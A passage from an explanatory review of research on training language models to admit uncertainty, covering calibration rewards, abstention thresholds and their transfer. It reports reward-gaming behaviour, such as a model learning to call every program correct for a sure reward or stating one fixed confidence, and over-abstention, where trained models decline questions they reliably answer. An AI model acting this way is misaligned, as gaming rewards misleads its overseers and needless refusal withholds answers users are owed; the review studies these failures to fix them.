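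Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, which limits the proposal in practice. The proposal is also for tests, and training a model on such instructions may not teach it to follow them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They put a random threshold in each prompt, using the preprint's wording, and set the penalty to match. The trained model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold, and too often when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues think the constantly changing penalty made the reward too noisy to learn from. This was a preliminary run with one small model, so a larger model or longer training might do better.

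### Rewarding an honest probability

Wu and colleagues then tried a different approach, in which the model answers and states its confidence as a number. A simple rule can then show the answer if the confidence meets whatever threshold is chosen, and "I don't know" otherwise. For this to work, the reward has to make stating confidence honestly the best policy.

The penalty scheme provides such a reward. For a given threshold t, let a right answer score 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. These are the earlier scores multiplied by 1 − t, so the threshold is the same. Now suppose the model states its confidence p first, and the trainer then draws t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If t is below p, the answer counts. If t is above p, the model has abstained. Averaged over all thresholds, the model earns

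if right: ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2

if wrong: ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2

Let q be the true chance that the answer is right. The average reward is then

q(p − p²/2) + (1 − q)(−p²/2) = qp − p²/2 = q²/2 − (p − q)²/2

The model's choice of p affects only (p − q)²/2, the amount it loses on average when its stated confidence p differs from q, the actual chance that its answer is right. This loss is zero when p equals q, so the best p is q. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.245 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.2 and stating 50% earns 0.225.

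The other part, q²/2, grows with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can name any date, as long as it states a confidence of 1/365. Any reasonable confidence threshold will then replace that date with "I don't know".

Doubling the reward changes none of this. It becomes 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit into one formula:

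reward = y − (p − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

Wu and colleagues reached this formula by averaging over thresholds. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had already reached it by subtracting the Brier score from an ordinary reward for being right, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

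Both terms are necessary. If the trainer used only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When a correct answer also earns a point, that strategy earns 0, and an honest answer with even a small chance of being right earns more on average.

Some proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. The logarithmic rule penalizes a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, a model that is 50% sure and says so scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better to give deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence and score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem, and that other scoring rules can too if their penalties are bounded. Wu and colleagues tested a capped version of the logarithmic rule, which amounts to drawing thresholds near 0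 and 1 more often than those in the middle.

### How well the confidence reward works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers each depend on two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but in two-thirds of the examples the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analyzed its doubts in writing and stated its confidence. An answer was labeled correct if it exactly matched the dataset's answer.

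The table compares RLCR with the untrained model, with training on a binary reward, and with a second model that learnt to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
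| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Binary reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The results for the binary reward match what a model would get if it always claimed to be certain. RLCR was almost as accurate and far better calibrated, without running a second large model.

However, the calibration error makes the improvement look larger than it is. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence for every question would have no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's 0.21 is only a little better. The RLCR model had mostly learnt how often it was right overall and had learnt less about which answers were right, as its AUROC of 0.69 also indicates. Some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may have come from detecting that the paragraphs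 lacked the answer, which is easier than detecting a gap in its own memory.

On 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%. A program called math-verify supplied the labels by checking the model's final answers. Here the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of how to analyse its doubts.

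Damani and colleagues tested whether the improvement in calibration came from the reward or from the written analysis, and it came mostly from the reward. When they asked the binary-reward model to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Wu and colleagues had more success at separating right answers from wrong ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose known final answers supplied the labels, and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The confidence reward led to an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 0.79 and 36.1% for the binary reward. Its Brier score was 0.161, better than the 0.239 it would have got by stating 39.5% confidence for every problem. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but had an AUROC of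 only 0.71. That comparison favours the small model because it was trained to state its confidence in mathematics, while GPT-5 was only prompted to do so.

The training algorithm also provides a measure of confidence that needs no extra reward. It includes a critic, a network that learns to predict the final reward while the model is still writing. When the reward is binary, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the chance that the answer is right. The critic had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.06 compared with 0.18 for the confidence the model stated.

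Mathematics may be an easy subject for this kind of training. Wu and colleagues saw the critic's estimate drop when the model's reasoning reached a contradiction, but not at the mistake that caused it. A model that recalls the wrong year for a battle doesn't run into a contradiction. Tests on other datasets are needed to show whether a habit learnt on mathematics problems helps with such facts.

The same researchers extended the reward to answers with several claims. The model states its confidence in each step of its solution, and the trainer combines these into one number and compares it with the final result. Multiplying the confidences lets the model stay overconfident about each step, because ten steps at 80% each give a product of only 11%. Taking the lowest confidence works better, since the model then has to give a low number to the step most likely to be wrong. When GPT-5 judged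 the individual steps, the AUROC was 0.79 with the lowest confidence and 0.74 with the product, compared with 0.62 before training.

Nobody had to label the steps for training, which saved a lot of work. But the method depends on having a final result that is wrong if a step is wrong. A biography has no such result, so somebody still has to check its statements one by one.

In all of these experiments, q is strictly the chance that the grader will mark the answer as right, so grading errors distort the confidence the model learns. For example, if the HotpotQA answer is "John F. Kennedy" and the model writes "President Kennedy", the exact comparison counts it as wrong, and the model learns to be less sure of a true answer.

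### Can agreement replace the answer key?

Wei, Damani, Wu and their colleagues all relied on datasets with known answers, and no such dataset covers every obituary. To use unchecked questions, a trainer could have the model answer each one ten times and treat the most common answer as correct when assigning rewards. The trainer could then use as many questions as computing resources allowed.

Self-agreement can help a trainer detect guessing. If a model has no record of a woman's birthday, its ten attempts will probably produce several dates, so agreement will be low. But agreement doesn't help the trainer catch errors that the model makes consistently, which Orgad and colleagues' probes also struggled to detect.

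Suppose y in the formula for the confidence reward is 1 when an answer matches another of the model's attempts, instead of when it is true. The model then earns the most by stating a confidence equal to the share of attempts that give that answer. For the battle that every document puts in the wrong year, all ten attempts give that year, so the model's best policy is to state 100% confidence in a false answer.

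The consistency check in the Nature paper gives an idea of how many errors would pass. It is a filter on finished models and doesn't train them, but it relies on the same signal. These percentages of the SimpleQA questions follow from Kalai and colleagues' scores, to within about a point:

| Model | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
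| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5. More than a third of the answers that Claude still gave were wrong. In some of these cases, the model may have judged two different answers to be consistent. More than two attempts would probably catch some of the other errors, but not those that the model makes every time.

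Agreement has another problem when used as a reward instead of a filter, because training can change how often a model's answers agree. A model that answered "1 January" to every question about an unknown birthday would have perfect agreement and earn the full reward. The trainer can prevent this by measuring agreement in a copy of the original model that training doesn't change.

The trainer could also use a small set of checked questions to measure how often an answer is right when all ten attempts agree on it. Suppose that on 1,000 checked questions, such answers are right 85% of the time. The trainer could then teach the model to state 85% confidence in them instead of 100%. This would make the model's stated confidence accurate on average, but the model would state 85% for the wrong year of the battle as well as for the correct dates, and with a threshold of 75% it would still give the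 wrong year.

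## Does the habit carry over to facts that nobody checked?

The habit partly carries over. Models trained to abstain do fairly well on new questions from the same source as their training questions. They do worse when the subject, the confidence threshold or the reason for not knowing changes.

Suppose a company checks the birthdays of 1,000 people and trains its model to give the ones it knows and decline the rest. The habit could then carry over to four kinds of new case:

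- New facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthdays.
- New subjects or datasets, such as drug doses or court cases.
- New thresholds. The trainers taught the model to answer above 50% confidence, and a hospital wants it to answer only above 90%.
- New reasons for not knowing. Every training question had an answer that the model might have missed, and a user now asks for the birthday of someone who never existed.

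Most of the successes described so far, such as Kang and colleagues', concern new facts of the same kind as those used in training. Solving the coverage problem requires the habit to carry over to other kinds of facts too, because users ask about subjects that no trainer thought to sample.

### Two rules that look alike in training

A model can learn when to abstain without using its internal confidence. Suppose it can correctly give the birthdays of 90 out of 100 famous people and 10 out of 100 obscure ones. If it follows a perfect confidence signal, it gives 100 right answers and declines the other 100 questions. If it has instead learnt to answer only when the person is famous, it also gives 100 answers, and 90 of them are right. A trainer could easily mistake the second model for one that uses its confidence to decide when to answer.

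Suppose both models are then asked for the birthdays of these people's mothers, and each has learnt five of them, all for mothers of famous people. The model that answers only when it is confident gives five right answers and declines the rest. The model that answers whenever the person is famous gives 100 answers, 95 of them wrong.

A surface rule, such as "abstain on obscure names", relies on features anyone could see in the question, while a confidence rule relies on what the particular model has learnt. The two rules agree wherever the surface feature tracks the model's knowledge, so good results on familiar types of question don't show which rule the model is using.

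A model trained to admit uncertainty may be responding to gaps in its own knowledge or to surface features of the question, such as an obscure name. Researchers can separate the two by changing one and holding the other fixed. They can fit a simple classifier to the surface features and see whether the trained model is better than the classifier at choosing which questions to express uncertainty about. They can also train a model on labels that describe what a different model knows. If the model has learnt only that obscure names are risky, those labels should work about as well as labels that describe its own knowledge. This test is weak when the two models know nearly the same facts, because their labels then hardly differ.

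### What a thousand graded answers can teach

The most encouraging evidence on new subjects comes from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to estimate the chance that a given answer was right. The full training set had about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, each with the model's answer and a mark for whether it was correct. They tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in a version where the model had to write the answer.

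About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model for its confidence or measuring how often ten sampled answers agreed. More examples kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. Checking 1,000 examples at five minutes each takes the 83 hours estimated earlier, so this result supports premise 3, that a modest sample is enough.

The estimates also held up on material unlike the training data. They were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects, even though the training set contained almost no social science. Models trained on multiple-choice questions could judge written answers, though this was harder than the reverse. It worked well only when training adjusted the language model itself, not when it added a probe and left the model unchanged.

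Programming tasks differed more from the training data. For Mistral 7B, the trained estimate had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.66 when the researchers asked the untrained model whether its answer was true. Calibration error fell from 0.70 to 0.21. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.80, but calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.46. Llama 2 7B solved only 3.2% of the tasks, so its AUROC rests on very few successes, and the high calibration error means its confidence must have been far too high. The estimate that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia had a similar weakness on arithmetic.

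Kapoor and colleagues trained one copy of a model to estimate whether another copy's answers were correct. They did not train a model to abstain, and they describe combining the two copies in a single model as future work. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade the written answers. When they compared it with human graders in five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy were off by 8.7 percentage points on average.

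### From one set of trivia to another

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested abstention itself. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on TriviaQA questions, then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. For a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0.

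They compared two approaches. In one, reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or say "I don't know". In the other, the original model always wrote an answer, and a selector decided whether to show it. The selector was a copy of the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to estimate the chance that a proposed answer to a question was right. A simpler filter used the original model's P(True), adjusted to match that model's accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions.

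The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, calculated from the published coverage and error rates. Each percentage is an average over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 45.3 / 34.1 / 20.6 | 14.8 / 42.3 / 42.9 |
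| Reinforcement learning, best version | 21.5 / 6.1 / 72.4 | 5.1 / 4.9 / 90.0 |
| Filter using P(True) | 15.6 / 4.6 / 79.8 | 3.9 / 6.8 / 89.3 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 / 4.5 / 69.1 | 5.4 / 4.1 / 90.5 |

The reluctance to guess carried over to NQ-Open, where the best version of reinforcement learning removed about 88% of the wrong answers, a larger share than on TriviaQA. But it also removed about 65% of the right ones, and only about half of the remaining answers were right, which is too low to justify answering under thresholds of 65% and 85%. Every method in the table scored below zero on NQ-Open, worse than a program that always said "I don't know", which would score zero.

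The selector's ranking of answers transferred better than its probabilities did. Its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.787, well above the 0.648 for the untrained model's P(True). But at the 85% threshold, 89% of the answers it showed on TriviaQA were right, compared with 66% on NQ-Open. This result fails Premise 2, which requires a given confidence to mean the same accuracy on both datasets.

Some of the shortfall came from the grading program, which counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched an accepted one. The researchers checked 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these marks raised the selector's average NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The check covered only a small part of the answers, so the true score could be higher still.

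A second study found the same problem and showed that it can make models either too confident or too cautious. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on TriviaQA and on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure topics. Moon adjusted each model's P(True) to match its accuracy on one dataset, then used it on the other with a threshold of 75%. With the adjustment from TriviaQA, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and got only about half of those right. With the adjustment from PopQA, they answered 11% of the TriviaQA questions and got nearly 90% of those right.

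Redoing such an adjustment may take little work. In a related test with one model, Moon found that a 75% threshold did worse than always abstaining when the adjustment was based on 100 graded questions, but better when it was based on 200. A company could therefore check a few hundred questions in each new subject instead of every fact in it. It would have to know which subjects its users ask about and notice when a question falls outside all of them.

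### Thresholds the model never practised

The large commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose. How often Moon's small models abstained hardly depended on the threshold, but it did depend on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In eight other open models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, the same change moved abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

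An evaluator who tried only one threshold could have wrongly concluded from the 91% that the models were following the rule. Moon tested whether they could apply the rule at all by telling them the probability that a proposed answer was right and asking whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

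Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the four models, to follow thresholds stated in the prompt. The training used TriviaQA questions and taught the model to answer whenever its adjusted P(True) exceeded the threshold. Moon trained one version on two thresholds and another on four. The table shows the share of test questions each version answered, and "new" marks thresholds that version was not trained on.

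| Stated threshold | Trained on 50% and 90% | Trained on 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.9% (new) | 63.8% |
| 40% | not tested | 53.7% (new) |
| 50% | 31.5% | 27.2% |
| 60% | 3.9% (new) | 18.9% (new) |
| 75% | 1.1% (new) | 4.7% (new) |
| 90% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%, when it should have answered more. Moon suspects that two practice thresholds were too few to interpolate between, especially since the 90% threshold called for abstaining on nearly every training question. The second version answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it beat constant abstention at the new thresholds of 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, because its choices at the new thresholds did not match the rule behind its training targets closely enough. This version came from a single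 training run with 50% more examples, so the extra practice may have helped as much as the extra thresholds.

Reinforcement learning produced a similarly weak response. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. When they raised the stated threshold from 65% to 85% in the test, the share of questions the model answered fell by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points for a comparison model trained on the same prompts with a fixed penalty that ignored the stated threshold. Tying the reward to the threshold therefore had no visible effect on how the model responded to it.

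One possible explanation is that the training method, like TruthRL's, compares each response's reward with those of the others in its group. Suppose the model responds eight times and always answers, with three right and five wrong. At a threshold of 60%, a right answer scores 0.4 and the other seven responses average −0.31. At 90%, a right answer scores 0.1 and the others average −0.61. The difference is 0.71 both times, so both thresholds train the model in the same way. The threshold affects training only if some of the eight responses are abstentions.

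A developer can avoid the problem of new thresholds by having the model state its confidence and letting a program apply the threshold, as Wu and colleagues did. This works only if the stated confidence is informative. Moon also tried to train models to state their confidence, but two of three copies of OLMo 3 learnt to state 29% for about 99% of their answers. Qwen2.5-7B learnt to vary its confidence, and applying a 75% threshold to that confidence did better than always abstaining.

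### Questions that nobody could answer

A stranger's birthday has an answer even if the model never learnt it, but some questions have no answer at all. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines a number x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. An expert should decline this question too, and can do so just by reading it carefully.

More capable models aren't reliably better at declining unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, as evidence that mainstream models often fail to abstain on many kinds of unanswerable questions. Its subtitle refers specifically to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Liang and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, declined fewer unanswerable questions than the related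 DeepSeek-V3 on all three benchmarks. R1 was still more accurate on answerable questions in the two benchmarks where they measured this.

They trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, to do better. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 examples in which DeepSeek-V3 had reasoned about a question and either answered it or explained what was missing. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined. Abstain-Test comes mostly from the same sources as the training examples, but they did not use the other two benchmarks in training.

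| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 3B | Abstain-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% | 40.1% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 63.8% |

The gain was 59 percentage points on the familiar sources but only about 10 on each of the others. SelfAware left little room for improvement, though the training still removed about half of the remaining failures. Abstain-R1 had much more room to improve on Abstain-QA, where it still answered 60% of the unanswerable questions. It beat two far larger models on all three benchmarks, so targeted training matters, but most of what it learnt seems specific to the kinds of question it was trained on.

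The training did little to make the model admit ordinary gaps in its knowledge. On the answerable questions in Abstain-QA, the share of wrong answers fell only from 31.8% to 29.9%. If the training had made the model more willing in general to admit what it doesn't know, the model should have declined many more of the questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

The reward explains much of this. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scored 1 if the model also explained correctly what was missing, 0.3 if it didn't, and any answer scored 0. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and thinks there is a chance u that the question is unanswerable. A guess earns nothing, while abstaining with a correct explanation earns on average

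u × 1 + (1 − u) × (−1) = 2u − 1

This is above zero only if u is more than one half. So even a model that is certain it doesn't know the answer does best by guessing, unless it also thinks the question is probably flawed. The reward therefore trains the model to spot flawed questions and guess on the rest.

Moon's training also didn't make the model admit ignorance more often in general. The version of OLMo 3 trained on two thresholds abstained 1.6 percentage points *less* often than before when the prompt gave no threshold and only told it to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Its training had included prompts without a threshold, and the target response to those was always an answer. In both studies, the training rewarded or demonstrated guessing outside the cases it was meant to fix. The results therefore show that honesty doesn't spread by itself when other parts of the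 training encourage guessing, but not that it can't spread.

Confidence estimates may generalise further than the habit of admitting uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues trained their estimators on questions with known answers, yet on SelfAware the estimators gave unanswerable questions lower probabilities than the untrained methods did. A program could decline some of these questions by applying a threshold to those probabilities, without training on unanswerable ones.

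### What the trained models had learnt

Kapoor and colleagues suspected that their estimators might have learnt which topics often lead to errors, without learning to judge the answers themselves. To test this, they retrained the estimators after replacing every answer in the training data with a wrong one, while keeping the original marks. The marks were now unrelated to the answers, so the estimators could use only the questions to predict them.

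These estimators still did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, so much of the signal came from the questions alone. But they did much worse than estimators fully trained on the real answers, which must have learnt something about whether an answer fits its question.

That something was not necessarily self-knowledge, because Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama 2's answers were right, even without access to Llama 2's activations. Mistral may simply have been able to answer more of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues had found that each of two similarly able models was somewhat better at predicting its own successes, so a model's own signal may add most when the other model judging its answers is no better at the questions. Kapoor and colleagues' result means that a company with one strong model and several weak ones can use the strong model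 to check the others, but it has no better model to check the strong one.

As a narrower control, Terven and colleagues used their selector's 8,000 training labels to readjust the original model's P(True). This brought almost no improvement, so the selector's gain did not come from having more labels. It could still have come from learning which kinds of question tend to go wrong.

Moon tested for surface rules most directly. The trained OLMo 3 chose which questions to answer better than a classifier that saw only the dataset, the type of fact and the popularity of the topic, so it had learnt more than to abstain on obscure topics. But it chose no better than a policy based on how often other models got each question right. Moon also trained a copy on another model's labels, keeping the number of answered questions the same, and this copy did as well as the original. Moon concludes that OLMo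 3 had learnt how hard questions are for models in general. That knowledge is useful but would not reveal a gap peculiar to one model, as in the Han Solo example. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did better with its own labels than with another model's, but this result comes from a single training run with 500 test questions.

Whether the trained OLMo 3 answered a question also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a stated threshold of 75%, it answered about 1% of the test questions. When Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the model answered 93% to 94%. For the version trained on four thresholds, the share rose from about 6% to 93%. Asking for a short reply doesn't change what the model knows, so a model that decided whether to answer by its confidence alone would have answered about as many questions as before.

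## What does it cost when a model abstains too often?

Any confidence threshold withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. Training can do more damage by making a model decline nearly every question, including ones it used to get right every time.

### Four outcomes and a curve

Take the earlier example of a model that would get 800 of 1,000 questions right, but abstains when its internal confidence is too low. Each question has one of four outcomes:

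| | Would have been right | Would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 720 right answers | 60 wrong answers |
| Model abstains | 80 needless abstentions | 140 justified abstentions |

A test normally records only the total number of abstentions, in this case 220. To find out which were needless, someone has to make the model answer those questions and check its answers.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, coverage is 78% and risk is 60/780, or 7.7%. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 20%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. As coverage shrinks, risk falls quickly if the confidence signal is good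 but stays the same if the model abstains at random.

The curve shows where abstention stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example, reducing coverage from 100% to 78% removed 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones. Raising the threshold further removed another 30 wrong answers and 360 right ones, so the user lost twelve right answers for every error avoided, and the risk stayed at 7.7%.

A single score can hide the effects of abstaining too often. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions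 it is most confident about. A fair comparison would test both models at the same coverage.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In the summary published with their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card, the report the company released with that model. (Their Nature paper has somewhat different figures for this benchmark, but the same pattern.)

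| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the scores per hundred questions are 22 − 26L for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 − 75L for o4-mini. The scores are equal when L = 2/49, or about 0.04. So gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, is the better choice for anyone who thinks an error does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

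The newer model still isn't cautious enough. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, while a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0. The newer model beats that program only if the penalty is below 22/26, or about 0.85.

The Nature experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of how many of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were needless. When the instructions set no penalty for wrong answers, the model answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only 5.8 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, so about nine in ten of its abstentions had been justified. On SimpleQA, this model's main fault is still answering too often.

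### When the penalty silences a model

In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov studied when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. In one experiment, a model judges whether a program is correct. It gets a fixed reward for answering "correct", because tests can't prove that verdict, but is rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it provides an input on which the program fails. If the fixed reward is larger than the average reward the model gets from looking for bugs, the model tends to learn to call every program correct.

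"I don't know" can also be a sure payment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty L. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time before training. Constant answering therefore breaks even at a critical penalty of

L* = 0.701/(1 − 0.701) ≈ 2.34

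They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and highest and one at each of the other two. Before training, the model declined to answer 2% of the test problems.

| Penalty | Relative to L* | Accuracy needed to break even | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
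| 9.4 | 4 times | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Below the critical penalty, it answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was too low to justify an answer. The model mostly learnt to make the same choice for all problems, instead of the best choice for each one as given by the threshold formula.

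This happens because an update on one problem changes how the model treats others. At a penalty of 9.4, answering a problem the model always solves earns 1 point more than abstaining, while answering one it solves half the time earns 4.2 points less on average (0.5 − 4.7). If both kinds of problem affect the same general willingness to answer, one problem the model solves half the time outweighs four it always solves. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover in a logic task before training and found that an update shifted the verdict on every item almost equally.

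The model kept answering under a penalty slightly above the critical one because its accuracy improved. With a penalty of 2.9, its accuracy when answering passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy and had reached only 77% to 80% when it stopped answering. Once every attempt in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from.

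Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward and making it harsher once the model is accurate enough. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained this way gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. When the same model was trained on the harsh reward from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered. They didn't try this schedule on abstention.

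### Why the usual safeguard fails

One might expect the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model to stop the collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it may not. Let σ be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their original value, and β the strength of the safeguard. Training then changes v at a rate proportional to

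σ(1 − σ) × [p − L(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)]

where p is again the chance of being right. The first two terms in the square brackets are the average score for answering, and the last is the pull back towards the original model. The factor σ(1 − σ) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model falls silent, the reward that would teach it to answer easy questions fades, and so does the safeguard.

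If each question had its own v, a weak safeguard would leave nearly all of them on the correct side of the threshold. The collapse occurs when the questions share parameters, as they do in a language model, and answering everything loses points on average.

Che and colleagues tested this on another copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, mixing trivia questions it usually got right with harder ones. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, measured on 500 easy questions kept out of training. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment that ignored the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so those rewards had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter version also stopped answering within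 ten steps and began again only after about 6,000 more.

A developer could easily miss a model's collapse into abstaining on every question, because the average reward rises as it happens. For example, a model that loses an average of half a point per question when it always answers can raise its average to zero by always abstaining.

The standard training algorithm also distorts the penalty, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight has seven abstentions and one answer, the result for that answer is √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold drops from 90% to 50%. TruthRL avoided this because its penalty was already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training questions may also have been easy enough to make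 always answering worthwhile.

### Turning up the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 and varied the score for "I don't know". They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the percentages of questions the models answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, with the threshold each score implies.

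| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
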